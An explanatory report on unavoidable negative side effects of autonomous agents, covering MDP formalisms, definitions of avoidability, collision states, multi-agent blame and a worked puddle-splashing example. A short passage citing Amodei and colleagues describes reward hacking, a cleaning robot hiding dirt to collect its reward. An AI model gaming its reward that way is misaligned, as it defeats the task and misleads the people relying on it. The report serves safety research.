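# Unavoidable negative side effects in autonomous agents

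## What is a negative side effect, and why do agents cause them?

The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) defines a negative side effect as an undesired effect of an autonomous agent's actions that occurs in addition to the effects its designers intended. An autonomous agent is a system that works out its own sequence of actions towards a goal without human intervention, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car. A car that arrives on time but drenches pedestrians by driving through puddles has completed its task and caused a negative side effect. Most research on the problem looks for ways to complete the same task without the harm. Sometimes no such way exists, for example when every road to the destination has puddles beside pedestrians. Researchers call such a side effect unavoidable. Dealing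 with unavoidable side effects also requires deciding whether the agent should go ahead at all, and how much of its task it should give up to do less harm.

### A car that minimises travel time

Researchers study these questions using Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model sequential choice with four parts: states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For a car that minimises travel time, a state might record its position, its speed and the traffic ahead. The actions include turning, speeding up and slowing down. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, which allows for events outside the car's control, such as a traffic jam. The reward R(s, a) is a number assigned to taking action a in state s. A designer who wants short travel times can set the reward to minus one for every minute on the road, so that the quickest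 trip earns the highest total.

The Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. A description of the road can contain enough information to predict travel time but not who will be splashed.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. It covers more than the car's route, since it also includes what the car does if it finds an exit closed. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy once. If chance affects what happens, one policy can produce many trajectories.

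Suppose the car can take a ring road or the back streets. The ring road takes 10 minutes when it is clear and 30 when it is jammed, and it is clear four times out of five. The back streets always take 15. A policy of taking the ring road then produces a 10-minute trajectory with probability 0.8 and a 30-minute trajectory with probability 0.2, for an expected trip of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 minutes. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. Here that is the ring road, at −14 against −15, even though one trip in five takes twice as long as the back streets would have. In the notation of Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the value of a policy π from a starting state s₀ is

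V_π(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)],

where the expectation E runs over all the trajectories that π can produce up to the final step T, and the optimal policy is the one that makes this value largest. Averages and single trajectories come apart for harm as they do for minutes. A policy can have a low expected harm and still, on some trajectories, soak somebody.

### Planning and learning

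There are two broad ways to find a good policy, and they differ in what the designer must know beforehand. In planning, the designer supplies the transition probabilities and rewards, and an algorithm computes a policy before the car moves. The usual technique is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the destination. For each action in a state, it adds the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, and the highest total becomes the state's value. At the junction, the algorithm compares −14 with −15 and picks the ring road.

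Reinforcement learning is for cases where nobody can write down a model of the environment. Murphy describes this as typical, since designers rarely know the transition probabilities of a real environment and the states may be too complicated to list. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with dynamic programming, which assumes known dynamics, whereas reinforcement learning estimates values or policies from sampled experience. The car, or a simulated copy of it, would drive both roads many times, collect the rewards and gradually come to choose the road with the higher reward.

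Learning from experience with real puddles and pedestrians does not necessarily make an agent safer. A car that drives through a puddle receives the same reward whether or not it splashes someone, unless the reward includes a penalty for splashing people. Driving through the puddle a thousand times can correct the car's estimate of the travel time, but it cannot add the missing penalty. Much training also takes place in simulators, and Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that designers leave the same kinds of gap in those.

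### How an incomplete model produces harm

Suppose the ring road at the junction has a bus stop with several people waiting behind a large puddle, while the back streets are dry. If the car's model contains only roads, speeds and times, the ring road still has an expected time of 14 minutes and the back streets 15, so the car takes the ring road and drives past the bus stop at full speed, splashing the people there. The car hasn't malfunctioned, because driving fast through puddles is optimal when only travel time counts. Saisubramanian and colleagues use this case to trace side effects to the limited scope of the agent's model. The agent's actions affect aspects of the environment that its model and objective leave out.

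The gap can lie in different parts of the model, and the repair depends on where it is. Sometimes the states already distinguish harmful situations from harmless ones, and only a penalty is missing. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as possible. The designer didn't consider that pushing the box over a rug would dirty it, so the robot takes the shortest path, across the rug. If the robot's state records the type of floor under the box, someone can add a penalty for rugs, a number that expresses how bad the side effect is, and the robot can plan again. If the state records only coordinates, a penalty learned on one rug doesn't help the robot avoid a rug elsewhere. If rugs are moved, the penalty becomes unreliable even at the coordinates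 where it was learned.

Designers leave such gaps partly because nobody can list every consequence of an action in advance, and partly because agents often end up in settings unlike those where they were tested. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a fault that emerged only once the machines were in use in Asia. People also differ in what they mind, so a behaviour that goes unnoticed in one household may be intolerable in another. These causes often overlap, as they did for the vacuum cleaner, which was in an unfamiliar setting and met a hazard that its designers had apparently not thought of.

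The 2022 paper defines side effects slightly more narrowly, as "undesired, unmodeled effects" of the agent's actions. The word "unmodeled" makes little difference for avoidable harm, since adding the harm to the model is mostly enough to prevent it. For unavoidable harm, the survey's wider definition works better. Adding puddles to a car's model does not remove them from the road, and the splash should still count as a side effect even if the car can predict it.

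Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a side effect does not by itself prove that an agent is misaligned, in the usual sense of having the wrong goals. Their example is a group of self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the street and stayed there, because the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into leaving. The goal of not hitting obstacles was good, and engineers fixed the problem by adding the missing knowledge. The example is slightly awkward, since what went wrong was mostly the trip itself rather than a side effect of it. Their other argument is stronger and directly concerns unavoidable harm. A user who learns that a system's side effects are unavoidable may decide to accept the system as it is, and the harm then continues although the agent is doing what the user wants.

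### The broken vase

Most later work refers back to an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper that set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. In the example, a robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the same score whatever happens to the rest, so even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption.

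A designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but a room contains many other things an agent could damage, such as electrical sockets and plaster walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise each one. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general approach, arguing that knocking over furniture is bad for almost any task and that a random change to a place people have arranged to suit themselves is more likely to hurt than help. They also distinguished side effects from reward hacking, in which the agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A cleaning robot causes a side effect if it breaks a vase while mopping, and hacks its reward if it covers the dirt with something it cannot see through and collects its reward for a clean floor.

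"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gives two versions of what the designer should have asked for: "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", or perform the task but avoid side effects to the extent possible. If the robot can go around the vase, the two requests amount to much the same thing. If vases block every path, the robot cannot satisfy the first request, but it can still satisfy the second by doing as little damage as possible. The paper treats the two as near equivalents, which is reasonable for the examples it considers.

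Later researchers built on the general approach. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included a small test environment for irreversible side effects, modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the work that followed, including methods that penalise an agent for making states unreachable or for changing its ability to pursue other goals. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that, for language-model agents that use software tools, researchers have mostly considered side effects during evaluation, for instance by having another language model imitate the real tools.

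### Seven properties of side effects

A puddle splash, a broken vase and a dirty rug have little in common beyond being unwanted, and a method that works for one may fail on another. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues classifies side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Possible values | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | A splash is a nuisance; a car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals is a danger to life |
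| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall, though perhaps not the robot that marked it; a vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Splashing is unavoidable if all roads to the destination have puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A box-pushing robot seldom dirties a rug, except in a building where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot may scratch the wall on only 20% of the occasions when it slips |
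| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's sensors may or may not register the scratch |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Stopping for seagulls ends the trip; splashing a pedestrian leaves it unaffected |

On severity, the survey conjectures that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but too minor to justify withdrawing the product. It gives no count to support this, though the puddle case fits well. On observability, it notes that an agent can detect a scratch on the wall without having any information that scratches are undesirable. Feedback from a person might help such an agent, but better sensors would not. On exclusivity, most research concerns side effects that don't interfere with the agent's task, because designers can miss these more easily than side effects that make the agent fail.

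Unlike most of the other properties of a side effect, avoidability can't be determined from the harm alone. A broken vase is irreversible in any room, but splashing a pedestrian is avoidable only if the town has a dry road. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's artificial-intelligence textbook (section 13.10, *Social Impact*) illustrates both avoidable and unavoidable side effects with a delivery robot. The robot can be expected to keep its coffee off the carpet and steer clear of cats, but if it works outdoors it may be unable to avoid crushing ants.

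It is not clear how well existing methods handle unavoidable side effects. The survey compares ten methods for reducing side effects and marks two as meant for avoidable harm and eight as indifferent to whether the harm is avoidable. The 2022 paper, by the same three authors, discusses seven of the ten and describes all seven as targeting avoidable side effects. These descriptions are compatible only if "indifferent" means that a method still runs when every course of action does harm, which leaves open how well it works in that case.

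## When exactly is a side effect unavoidable?

Measuring how well a method copes with unavoidable harm requires a way to tell which harms are unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues provide one in their 2022 paper, using four short definitions, the last of which is easy to misread.

### The four definitions

The definitions start from N(ζ, E), the probability that the side effect occurs when the agent follows trajectory ζ (zeta) in environment E. N is 0 for a drive along a dry road and 1 for a drive that splashes water over a crowded bus stop. When an agent can do several kinds of harm, each kind i has its own function Nᵢ.

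A side effect is Markovian if it appears immediately after a single action, as a splash does. One can then work out N separately for each state and action. Other harms build up, so N depends on the whole trajectory. For example, one lorry driving past a house at night may wake nobody, while ten may wake the whole street.

The penalty is a separate function of the trajectory and the environment, and it also depends on how much the user tolerates.

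The fourth definition says that a side effect is avoidable in an environment if some policy completes the assigned task with N = 0 on all the trajectories it can produce. Otherwise the side effect is unavoidable. Write Π for the set of policies that complete the task, and ζ ~ π for "ζ is a trajectory that π can produce". With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the two cases are

avoidable: ∃π ∈ Π, ∀ζ ~ π: N(ζ, E) = 0

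unavoidable: ∀π ∈ Π, ∃ζ ~ π: N(ζ, E) > 0.

Finding one policy that avoids a side effect proves that it is avoidable, but proving that it is unavoidable requires showing that every policy in Π causes it. A planner that has tried only a few policies may therefore wrongly classify a side effect as unavoidable.

A side effect is unavoidable if every policy has some chance of causing it, however small, so it need not happen every time. For example, splashing people could be unavoidable for a car that still arrives on most days without wetting anyone.

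The methods in the 2022 paper cover a narrower class of side effects than the definitions do. They address harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical, don't prevent the agent from finishing its task, and always occur when the agent takes certain actions in certain states. If such a harm is also Markovian, N is either 0 or 1 for each state and action. The harm is then unavoidable if the agent can't finish the task by taking only actions for which N is 0 in the current state.

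### Unavoidable for this task, in this place

The set Π contains only policies that complete the task. A car could avoid splashing anyone by staying parked, but that policy is not in Π, so it doesn't make the splash avoidable. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) likewise require their robot to reach its goal, because it could otherwise stay where it is and change nothing, which they call "trivially safe".

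"Unavoidable" is therefore short for "unavoidable if the agent does this task in this environment". Harm can be unavoidable in this sense without being necessary, let alone acceptable, because the agent might decline the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that rearranging the agent's surroundings, for instance by rolling up the rug, can also remove side effects that were unavoidable before.

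Whether a side effect is unavoidable can even depend on what the agent senses. Suppose a cleaner mops one of two corridors each night, and a delivery robot leaves tracks on wet floors. If the robot's state records which corridor is wet, it can always take the dry one. If the state omits this, every policy the robot can follow has some chance of leaving tracks, so they are unavoidable for that robot, even though one that could sense which corridor was wet would be able to avoid them.

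### One harm on every route, or some harm on every route

Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that has to turn off a switch in the far corner of a building. It can either cross a carpet and dirty it, or go through a room where it has to move one of two boxes out of the way and then open a door. Suppose the owner minds all of these changes.

| Route | Carpet | Box 1 | Box 2 | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
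| Across the carpet | Dirty | Untouched | Untouched | Shut |
| Through the room, past box 1 | Clean | Moved | Untouched | Opened |
| Through the room, past box 2 | Clean | Untouched | Moved | Opened |

Every column contains at least one route that leaves the item alone, so each of the four harms is avoidable. Every row contains at least one harm, so the robot cannot avoid them all. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

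one particular harm on every route: ∃i, ∀π ∈ Π, ∃ζ ~ π: Nᵢ(ζ, E) > 0

some harm or other on every route: ∀π ∈ Π, ∃i, ∃ζ ~ π: Nᵢ(ζ, E) > 0.

If one particular harm lies on every route, then every route does some harm, but the reverse is not always true, as the switch robot shows. Under the fourth definition, this robot's harm is avoidable if N is the probability of dirtying the carpet, but unavoidable if N is the probability of causing at least one of the four harms. A tester who checked the harms one at a time would find each one avoidable, and might wrongly conclude that the robot has a harmless way to reach the switch.

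A second example in the same paper contains both patterns. Two paths lead to a switch. Both change feature 1 of the environment, but the upper path also changes feature 2 and the lower path also changes feature 3. The robot can't avoid changing feature 1, but it can choose between changing 2 and changing 3. Zhang and colleagues describe such cases with irreducible infeasible sets, a concept they adapt from linear programming. Each set is a group of features that the robot can't leave unchanged all at once, although it could leave the rest unchanged if the owner allowed any one of them to change. If a set has only one feature, every route changes that feature. In this example, the sets are {1} and {2, 3}.

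For the building with the carpet, the same definition gives the sets {carpet, door} and {carpet, box 1, box 2}. Each set has more than one member, which confirms that no single harm is unavoidable there. The carpet is in both sets, so the owner only needs to let the robot dirty it. An owner who doesn't allow that must let the robot open the door and move one of the boxes.

### What unavoidable does not mean

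Whether a side effect is avoidable doesn't depend only on whether it is reversible. A robot may be able to walk around a vase that it would break irreversibly, while a car may have to splash someone if every road has puddles, even though wet clothes dry. But avoidability can depend on whether a harm that the agent undoes still counts. Zhang and colleagues forbid their robot ever to be in a state where a protected feature differs from its starting value, so opening a door is a violation even if the robot shuts it again. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), compare only the end of a plan with the beginning, so a route through the room has no side effect on the door if the robot closes it afterward.

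Klassen and colleagues also use a relative standard, looking for plans with the fewest side effects. Whenever the task is possible, at least one plan meets this standard, so a planner can find one without knowing whether a harmless plan exists. In one of their examples, a truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. The direct route cuts the animals off from three goals. If the truck cleans some squares after reaching them, it cuts the animals off from only one goal, which is better but still not harmless.

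The fourth definition does not depend on severity, because it uses N and not the penalty. A delivery robot may be unable to avoid crushing ants even when it can avoid a fatal accident. If a user becomes more tolerant of splashes, the penalty for a splash falls, but this does not change whether the robot can avoid it.

A harm that prevents the agent from completing its task can be unavoidable only if no policy is certain to complete the task. Suppose a robot that falls down the stairs can never finish its delivery. Any policy that is certain to complete the delivery must then prevent the fall on every trajectory, so the fall is avoidable if such a policy exists.

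A harm can be avoidable even if the agent doesn't know about it. For example, an agent may not know N or realize that it is dirtying a rug, even though a clean path is available the whole time.

People often call a harm unavoidable when they mean only that the best policy for the task causes it, and this is probably the most common source of confusion. Saisubramanian and colleagues imagine a box-pushing robot that would take ten times as long to go round a rug as to cross it, and suggest that its user may prefer some dirt on the rug. The dirt is still avoidable, because the robot can complete the task by going round. They test for avoidability using slack, the largest loss in task performance that the agent may accept in order to reduce side effects. Some finite slack is enough to remove any avoidable harm, so their procedure returns an infinite slack only when the harm is unavoidable.

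The formal definition can count harm that would have happened anyway, because N is the probability of an event and isn't compared with what would have happened without the agent. If a garden sprinkler soaks the people at the bus stop at nine o'clock whatever the car does, then N for "people at the bus stop get wet" is 1 on every trajectory, and the formalism classes the soaking as an unavoidable side effect of driving. The verbal definition excludes this case, because a side effect has to be an effect of the agent's actions. The formalism can be fixed by counting only harm beyond what would occur if the agent did nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a comparison of this kind in their experiments, when they adapt a rival method that penalises departures from a baseline. Amodei and colleagues had warned, in a passage that Klassen and colleagues quote, that an agent penalised for every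 difference from the starting state, whatever caused it, would also resist natural changes and other agents' actions.

Finally, some harm is a means to the goal. The robot cannot get through the room unless the door opens, whereas the car would reach its destination just as well if the puddle somehow stayed still. Moral philosophers often treat this difference as important, and many reserve the term "side effect" for harm that contributes nothing to the goal. Klassen and colleagues, however, use the term for any change that the goal does not explicitly prescribe, including the opened door. The formal definition fits this broader usage, since N depends on whether a harm occurs, not on its purpose. Someone who thinks harm is worse when it is a means would have to express that in the penalty.

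### Crashes that no steering can prevent

Robotics has an older concept that seems much the same, the inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) defines it as a state from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. Steven LaValle gives a simple example in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his planning textbook, where a vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall.

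*An Efficient and Generic 2D Inevitable Collision State-Checker* (Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard, 2008) makes the same distinction as the switch robot example. It defines the set of states from which every trajectory hits one particular object, and the larger set from which every trajectory hits some object. To compute the larger set, the method finds the states from which each trajectory would hit at least one object, then keeps the states common to all trajectories. A car between a lorry and a wall is in the larger set if it can miss either one, but only by hitting the other.

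A robot in an inevitable collision state will collide whatever it does, while an agent with an unavoidable side effect can usually still refuse the task. LaValle describes a car that has entered a dead-end alley and cannot reverse. He does not count a crash as inevitable, because the car can still stop. If the car's task were to keep moving for another ten minutes, and the alley were short, the crash would be unavoidable under the fourth definition.

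The two notions also set different thresholds of probability. A side effect is unavoidable if every permitted behaviour has a probability of harm above 0. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues show that a collision is inevitable in the robotic sense when every trajectory available to the robot has a collision probability of 1. They introduced this probabilistic version of the test because a robot among pedestrians can't know where people will walk, and a yes-or-no test would make it stop and wait far too often.

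*Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2011) describes a related problem. If a robot doesn't know how nearby objects will move, the cautious assumption is that each may go anywhere its top speed allows. The region each object might occupy then grows until it covers the whole workspace, and no state guarantees that the robot can avoid a collision. The paper therefore adopts a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be at rest if a collision takes place. Similarly, a strict standard for side effects can't help an agent choose among its options if it rules them all out, so the agent needs a standard it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

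The robotic concept also makes explicit that whether a side effect is unavoidable depends on where the agent starts, a point the fourth definition leaves in the background. LaValle's small aeroplane may be bound to crash once it has flown into a cave of narrow corridors, though it could have turned away beforehand. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies the concept to real aircraft of this type, and treats a state as safe if at least one collision-free path of unlimited length leads from it. A side effect can likewise be avoidable at the start of a task and unavoidable halfway through because of an earlier choice by the agent, so an agent that reports unavoidable harm may have caused the situation itself.

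### If the task is impossible

Suppose the switch is behind a locked door and the robot can't reach it. No policy completes the task, so the set Π is empty. That means no policy completes the task without breaking the vase in the next room, so breaking the vase counts as unavoidable. So does every other harm, including harms the robot could not cause.

If an agent cannot complete its task at all, the definition counts any harm as unavoidable, which is logically correct but no use in practice. An owner who hears that the harm in reaching a switch is unavoidable will think about whether the switch is worth it, even though the agent cannot reach it. The querying method of Zhang and colleagues finds that no safe policy exists both when the task is impossible and when it is possible only with harm. The remedy is to check first whether the task is possible with every kind of harm permitted, and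 to ask about avoidability only if it is.

### Harm that several agents cause together

So far Π has contained only one agent's policies. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that do little or no harm alone but cause harm together. In its main example, several warehouse robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time, so people cannot get through.

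Suppose there are three robots, and two shelves are enough to block the corridor. If one robot takes another route, the other two still block it. No robot can therefore avoid the harm alone while the others carry on as before, but the team can avoid it by having two robots wait. Whether the blockage is avoidable depends on whether Π contains policies for one robot or joint policies for all three.

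To decide which robots should change course, Rustagi and Saisubramanian divide the joint penalty into individual shares. They calculate how far the penalty would fall if only the things under one robot's control were different, such as the size of the shelf it carries. For each robot, they add this reduction to the largest penalty possible in the environment, halve the sum, and divide the actual penalty in proportion to the results. (A tiny constant in the formula prevents division by zero.) Suppose the current penalty is 10, which is also the maximum, and robot A could have cut it to 4 while robot B could not have reduced it. A scores (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 and B scores (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, so A is assigned about 6.2 of the penalty and B about 3.8, even though B could not have helped.

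The method considers one robot's changes at a time, so it has difficulty with the three-robot corridor. If the penalty depends only on whether people can pass, no robot can reduce it alone, so all three get equal blame and the numbers don't show that two of them have to move. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiments avoid this problem because their penalty rises with each additional robot, so one robot's departure always lowers it a little.

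They tested the method in simulation with 25 robots, varying how many of them revised their policies. In some cases harm remained even when all 25 did. They explain that the robots put optimal task completion first, which may be impossible without harm. This harm is unavoidable in the weaker sense, since a slower joint policy might still be harmless. In a test with two real robots, the floor plan and the area assigned to each made some harm inevitable, but much of it could still be prevented. The share of harmful states fell from 40.33% without mitigation to 10.33% with the blame method. It rose to 46.83% with a competing method in which robots take others' interests into account.

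Logicians who study responsibility have also asked what a group can prevent. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), a coalition is to blame for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. Yazdanpanah and Dastani (2018), in *Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility (Extended Abstract)*, measure how many more members a group would need to prevent an outcome. In the corridor, each robot would need one partner to do so.

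This literature uses a stricter test than Rustagi and Saisubramanian, who hold the other robots' behaviour fixed. Here, a strategy to prevent an outcome has to work whatever the others do. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) considers two factories on one river, each with 20 kg of a pollutant, enough to kill the fish. If only factory A dumps, it could have saved the fish by holding back, given what B actually did. But A couldn't have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped too. The paper therefore finds that neither factory is individually responsible whenever at least one of them dumps.

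Putting several parties under common control can close such gaps, depending on which parties are combined. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives an example with three factories and several lakes. When one company takes over the first two factories, it can do things that neither could do alone, including guarantee that the fish in one lake die. There are still outcomes for which nobody is responsible. Under a different division of the factories, one company can save the fish at some point on every path that leads to harm.

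## Is splashing pedestrians really unavoidable in the puddle example?

Saisubramanian and colleagues illustrate unavoidable side effects with the example of a car that can't reach its destination without driving through puddles. Elsewhere in their survey, though, they describe the car's fault as failing to slow down. Driving slowly through the puddles might not splash anyone, so splashing is unavoidable only if the car can't slow down or would splash pedestrians even at low speed.

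The same three researchers simulated a version of the puddle problem for their 2022 paper, and their car can slow down. It moves in four directions across a 15-by-15 grid and tries to reach its goal at the lowest cost. A slow move costs 2 and a fast move costs 1. Driving through a puddle splashes water only if the car is going fast, and the penalty is 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Saisubramanian and colleagues used five maps, varying the start, the goal and the positions of the puddles and pedestrians. They report no results for unavoidable harm in this experiment because the car can always avoid splashing by driving slowly, and could do so even if every cell contained a puddle.

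To study unavoidable harm, they used the box-pushing robot and removed every clean path to its goal. Pushing more gently doesn't keep the floor clean, so the robot can't avoid the harm the way the car can by slowing down. In a second driving experiment, they replaced the puddles with potholes, which jolt the passenger or damage the car if it drives over them fast. Slowing down always prevents this harm too. Neither driving experiment therefore shows how well the methods handle unavoidable harm, even though the survey's example of such harm is a car among puddles.

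### Two routes to the same place

A small road network, used here only as an illustration, shows what determines whether splashing is unavoidable. It uses the costs and penalties of the puddle experiment and adds them up without discounting, so a unit of time counts the same at the end of the trip as at the start. The network has two routes, and the car can change speed from one cell to the next.

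| Route | Cells | Puddles | Fast all the way | Slow at puddles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3, one of them beside a pedestrian | Time 10, penalty 20 | Time 13, penalty 0 |
| B | 14 | 1, with nobody near | Time 14, penalty 5 | Time 15, penalty 0 |

Suppose first that the car can only drive fast. On route A it incurs a penalty of 10 for the puddle beside the pedestrian and 5 for each of the other two, for a total of 20. On route B it incurs a penalty of 5. Both routes have a puddle, so the side effect of spattering water is unavoidable. Route A is quicker and route B does less harm, so the choice depends on how heavily the penalty weighs against time.

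If the car can slow down, it can follow route A without splashing anyone by driving seven cells fast and three slowly, which takes 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13 units of time. The side effect is now avoidable, though the roads and puddles are the same. The detour is also pointless, since driving carefully on route A is quicker and splashes less than driving fast on route B.

A car that can't tell a puddle from dry road could still avoid splashing pedestrians by driving slowly along all of route A, which would take 20 units of time. But it may not learn to do this. When Saisubramanian and colleagues withheld the features for puddles and pedestrians from the simulated car's training data, the car was worse at learning to reduce the penalty.

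Almost every real car can slow down, but a planner considers only the actions in its model. If a designer models driving at a single speed, the planner will find that splashing is unavoidable even if the car's brakes work perfectly. Anyone told that a side effect is unavoidable should therefore check whether the model leaves out something the machine can do.

### If the car has a deadline

Suppose the car can slow down, but the passenger must arrive within 12 units of time to catch a train. Route B is now too long at any speed. On route A the car has two units to spare, enough to slow down at two of the three puddles. Its best policy is to slow down at the puddle beside the pedestrian and at one other, and to take the remaining one fast, for a penalty of 5. Every policy that meets the deadline spatters some water, so the side effect is unavoidable, though it would be avoidable with a deadline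 of 13.

This verdict assumes that arriving on time is part of the task. If the passenger has no train to catch and just refuses to lose more than two units compared with the fastest trip, the limit of 12 comes from slack. The harm then counts as avoidable, because arriving at 13 would still complete the task. The car drives the same way in both cases, but the difference matters to the passenger, who could prevent the harm by accepting a later arrival if there were no train to catch.

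Many passengers may be fairly patient. In the talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian summarised a user study about self-driving cars with 183 valid responses. Respondents were generally willing to take a longer route to avoid a bumpy ride. They were answering a questionnaire and weren't late for anything, so this is weak evidence about what people would accept on an actual trip. It also concerns the passenger's own comfort, and people may be less willing to accept a delay to spare a stranger discomfort.

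### A small chance of a splash

In the experiment, slow driving never spatters water. Suppose instead that it does so with probability 0.1 at each puddle, independently, and there is no deadline. If the car slows at all three puddles on route A, the chance of at least one splash is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, and the expected penalty is 0.1 × (10 + 5 + 5) = 2. On route B, the chance is 0.1 and the expected penalty is 0.5, for a trip of 15 units.

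No policy brings the probability of splashing pedestrians to zero, so under the strict definition the side effect is unavoidable. It is also unavoidable for the car that can only drive fast, but the lowest penalty that car can achieve is 5, ten times the 0.5 that the careful car can expect on route B. An owner who knew only that the harm was unavoidable in both cases would not know that the careful car does much less of it.

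A natural repair is to call a side effect avoidable if some policy keeps its probability below a small threshold. But someone then has to decide whether the threshold applies to each puddle or to the whole trip. A limit of 0.2 per puddle would permit both routes, while 0.2 per trip would permit only route B. If the chance of a splash at each puddle were still 0.1, the chance of at least one splash on a road with 20 puddles would be about 0.88. The threshold would also have to depend on severity, because a risk that is acceptable for wet trousers is not acceptable for a broken leg. The strict definition avoids these decisions by requiring a probability of zero, but it therefore treats a remote chance of harm like a certainty.

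For choosing a route, the expected penalty for splashing is more useful than a verdict on whether splashing is unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest a similar approach to a related problem, in which one state in the agent's model represents several real situations of differing severity. Their methods can then use an expected penalty that accounts for how likely each situation is.

### Draining the puddles

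If the council drains every puddle, even the car that can only drive fast can take route A in 10 units of time without splashing anything. The harm disappears although the car and its task haven't changed, and heavy rain could refill the puddles and make it unavoidable again.

Draining only the puddle on route B would also make the harm avoidable, because the fast car would then have one dry route. But it might not prevent any splashes, because a car that optimized only for time would still take route A, past the pedestrian, which is four units shorter. To protect the pedestrian from that car, the council would have to drain the puddle where the pedestrian stands.

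### Which splashes count

So far, this report has counted every splash as a side effect, even on empty pavement, because the experiment gives such splashes a penalty of 5. If only splashing a pedestrian counts, the conclusions about avoidability change.

| Situation | Lowest expected penalty | Spattering any water | Splashing a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car can only drive fast | 5 | Unavoidable | Avoidable, by route B |
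| The car can slow down | 0 | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| The car can slow down but must arrive within 12 | 5 | Unavoidable | Avoidable, by slowing down beside the pedestrian |
| Slow driving splashes with probability 0.1 | 0.5 | Unavoidable | Avoidable, by route B |
| The council drains every puddle | 0 | Avoidable | Avoidable |

On this network, splashing a pedestrian becomes unavoidable only when several changes are combined. For example, if the car has to arrive within 12 and slow driving still splashes with probability 0.1, the deadline rules out route B, and the car splashes the pedestrian on route A with probability at least 0.1. Splashing is also unavoidable if the car can only drive fast and someone is also standing beside the puddle on route B. So every route the car can use must have a pedestrian within reach of the water, not just a puddle, and the car must have no reliable way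 to pass without splashing them.

A broader definition of the harm makes it harder to avoid. In the talk, Saisubramanian mentioned damage to the car, as well as wet pedestrians, as a consequence of being unable to avoid puddles. Slowing down reduces the spray, but it may not protect the engine if the water is deep. A car that never splashes anyone could therefore still be unable to avoid damaging itself.

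Once the harm is specified, whether it is avoidable depends on the available actions, what counts as completing the task, whether a small chance of harm counts, and the environment. Adding an action can make an unavoidable harm avoidable but never the reverse, because the car can still follow all its old policies. Making the task stricter can only have the opposite effect, because it only removes policies. Changing the environment can have either effect.

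Saisubramanian's talk gives a similar list of factors that determine whether side effects occur: the system's capabilities, the environment, the assigned task, and the user's preferences and tolerance. Tolerance affects avoidability only if the user no longer considers the effect undesirable, as might happen when water splashes onto an empty pavement.

### Puddles and floods on real roads

English law also treats splashing pedestrians as a matter of how someone drives. The *Road Traffic* guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, gives driving through a puddle and splashing pedestrians as a possible example of inconsiderate driving. The offence requires that the driving fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver and that it inconvenience somebody. A splash on an empty pavement would presumably not qualify, though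 the simulated car receives a penalty of 5 for it. A splash that no careful driver could have prevented would not qualify either. The same list includes unnecessarily slow driving and braking without good cause, so slowing down can itself be inconsiderate. Keeping a pedestrian dry seems a good cause, but driving very slowly on a dry road in case there is a puddle probably isn't.

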